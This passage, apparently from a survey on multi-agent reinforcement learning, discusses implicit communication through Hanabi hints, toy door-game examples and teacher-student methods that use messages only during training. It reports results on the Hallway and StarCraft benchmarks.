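Agents can also learn to give hints new meanings. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) uses hints as symbols in a learned code for four players. With three partners, five colours and five ranks, a player has at most 30 possible hints, so each hint can carry up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits. Some hints are unavailable because a hint must match a card.

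An action that serves two purposes may serve either one poorly. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that partners can misread Hanabi hints because a hint may mean either "play this card" or "keep it". Wittner likewise finds that implicit communication is often ambiguous and performs worse than explicit messages.

The door game shows both problems if B can watch A walk to the doors. Suppose A can take a short path or a long one that reduces the team's reward by 0.2, and takes the long path only when the parcel is on the right. B correctly infers the parcel's location from the path, and the team earns 0.9 on average. Now suppose the short path is blocked a tenth of the time. If the parcel is on the left when this happens, A must take the long path, and B opens the wrong door. The average reward falls to 0.84.

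Conventions also depend on the partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes how human players agree on conventions through written guides or by playing many games together. It tests agents separately with partners they trained with and with unfamiliar ones. In the experiments on language instructions, people worked much better with agents when they knew the instructions the agents were trained with.

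An action can even inform an agent that has not started yet. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu et al., 2026) studies teams in which some agents start earlier and gather evidence that remains available to later ones. The method adds two training losses, without giving either role extra reward. One steers early agents towards actions that should improve later decisions, and the other teaches later agents how to use the evidence. In a door game where A can look behind a door and leave a mark for B, looking raises B's chance of success from ½ to 1, so the value of looking is ½.

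In all 60 comparisons, teams with this additional training completed more tasks on average, with a mean gain of 14.1 per cent. The agents send no additional messages during play. But the evidence already persists in these tasks, and the training needs a model of how likely each task is to be valid and how reliable the sensors are. The comparisons also do not show how teams with an explicit communication channel would have done.

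### Messages only during training

Some teams need messages to discover a good policy but not to carry it out. In the Hallway task, three agents start in corridors of two, six and ten squares and must all step into a shared goal at the same moment. An agent that knows its position and can count steps could follow a timetable. If all three agree to enter at step 10, an agent six squares away has four steps to spare and can walk back and forth. Each agent's local history is enough to carry out this plan, but the team gets a reward only when all the agents arrive together, so it rarely has a success to learn from. Wojtala and colleagues found that none of 13 methods that send no messages during play solved the task.

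The paper's own method trains two sets of networks at once, teachers and students. The teachers exchange summaries of their histories, while the students see only their own histories and learn to copy the teachers' best actions. CADP, an earlier method, lets agents communicate during training but gradually removes the links between them. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Task | QMIX | CADP | Students, no messages | Teachers, with messages |
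|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9.7 | 12.4 | 80.4 | 96.1 |
| StarCraft, eight units against nine | 56.2 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| StarCraft, six units against eight | 18.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 84.8 |
| SMACv2, ten units against eleven | 24.5 | 14.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |

The students' results varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of 22.5 points in Hallway and 32.4 in the battle of six against eight. The students did better in that battle when Wojtala and colleagues left out some of the method's corrections, so missing information is not the only cause of their deficit there.

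These corrections address the risk that a teacher chooses plans that its student cannot carry out. Suppose the team can take a sure reward of 0.8 or go on to the door game. With messages, the door game is worth 1, so the teacher goes on. Student B copies this choice but has no message, so the team earns only ½. Wojtala and colleagues therefore use the student's choice half the time when estimating the value of later steps. The door game is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and the teacher takes the sure reward. They also let the students choose more of the actions as training goes on. If the sure reward were 0.7, however, the estimate of 0.75 would still be too high, and the team would go on to the door game.

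In S2Q, Jo and colleagues keep track of several good joint actions, and the agents exchange information during training to agree on which alternative to try. They need to agree because an alternative is tested only if all of them try it at the same time. In the matching game, for example, a robot that tries the right door alone learns only that the robots failed to match. When the agents chose independently, their average win rate on six hard StarCraft maps fell from 73.4 to 46.2 per cent. After training, each agent follows its part of the best joint action without messages.

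Jo and colleagues also provide a version that keeps the messages during play, for tasks that agents cannot complete without them. One of its test maps is the battle with the scout and the hidden corner, where Kang and colleagues' agents could not infer what the scout saw.
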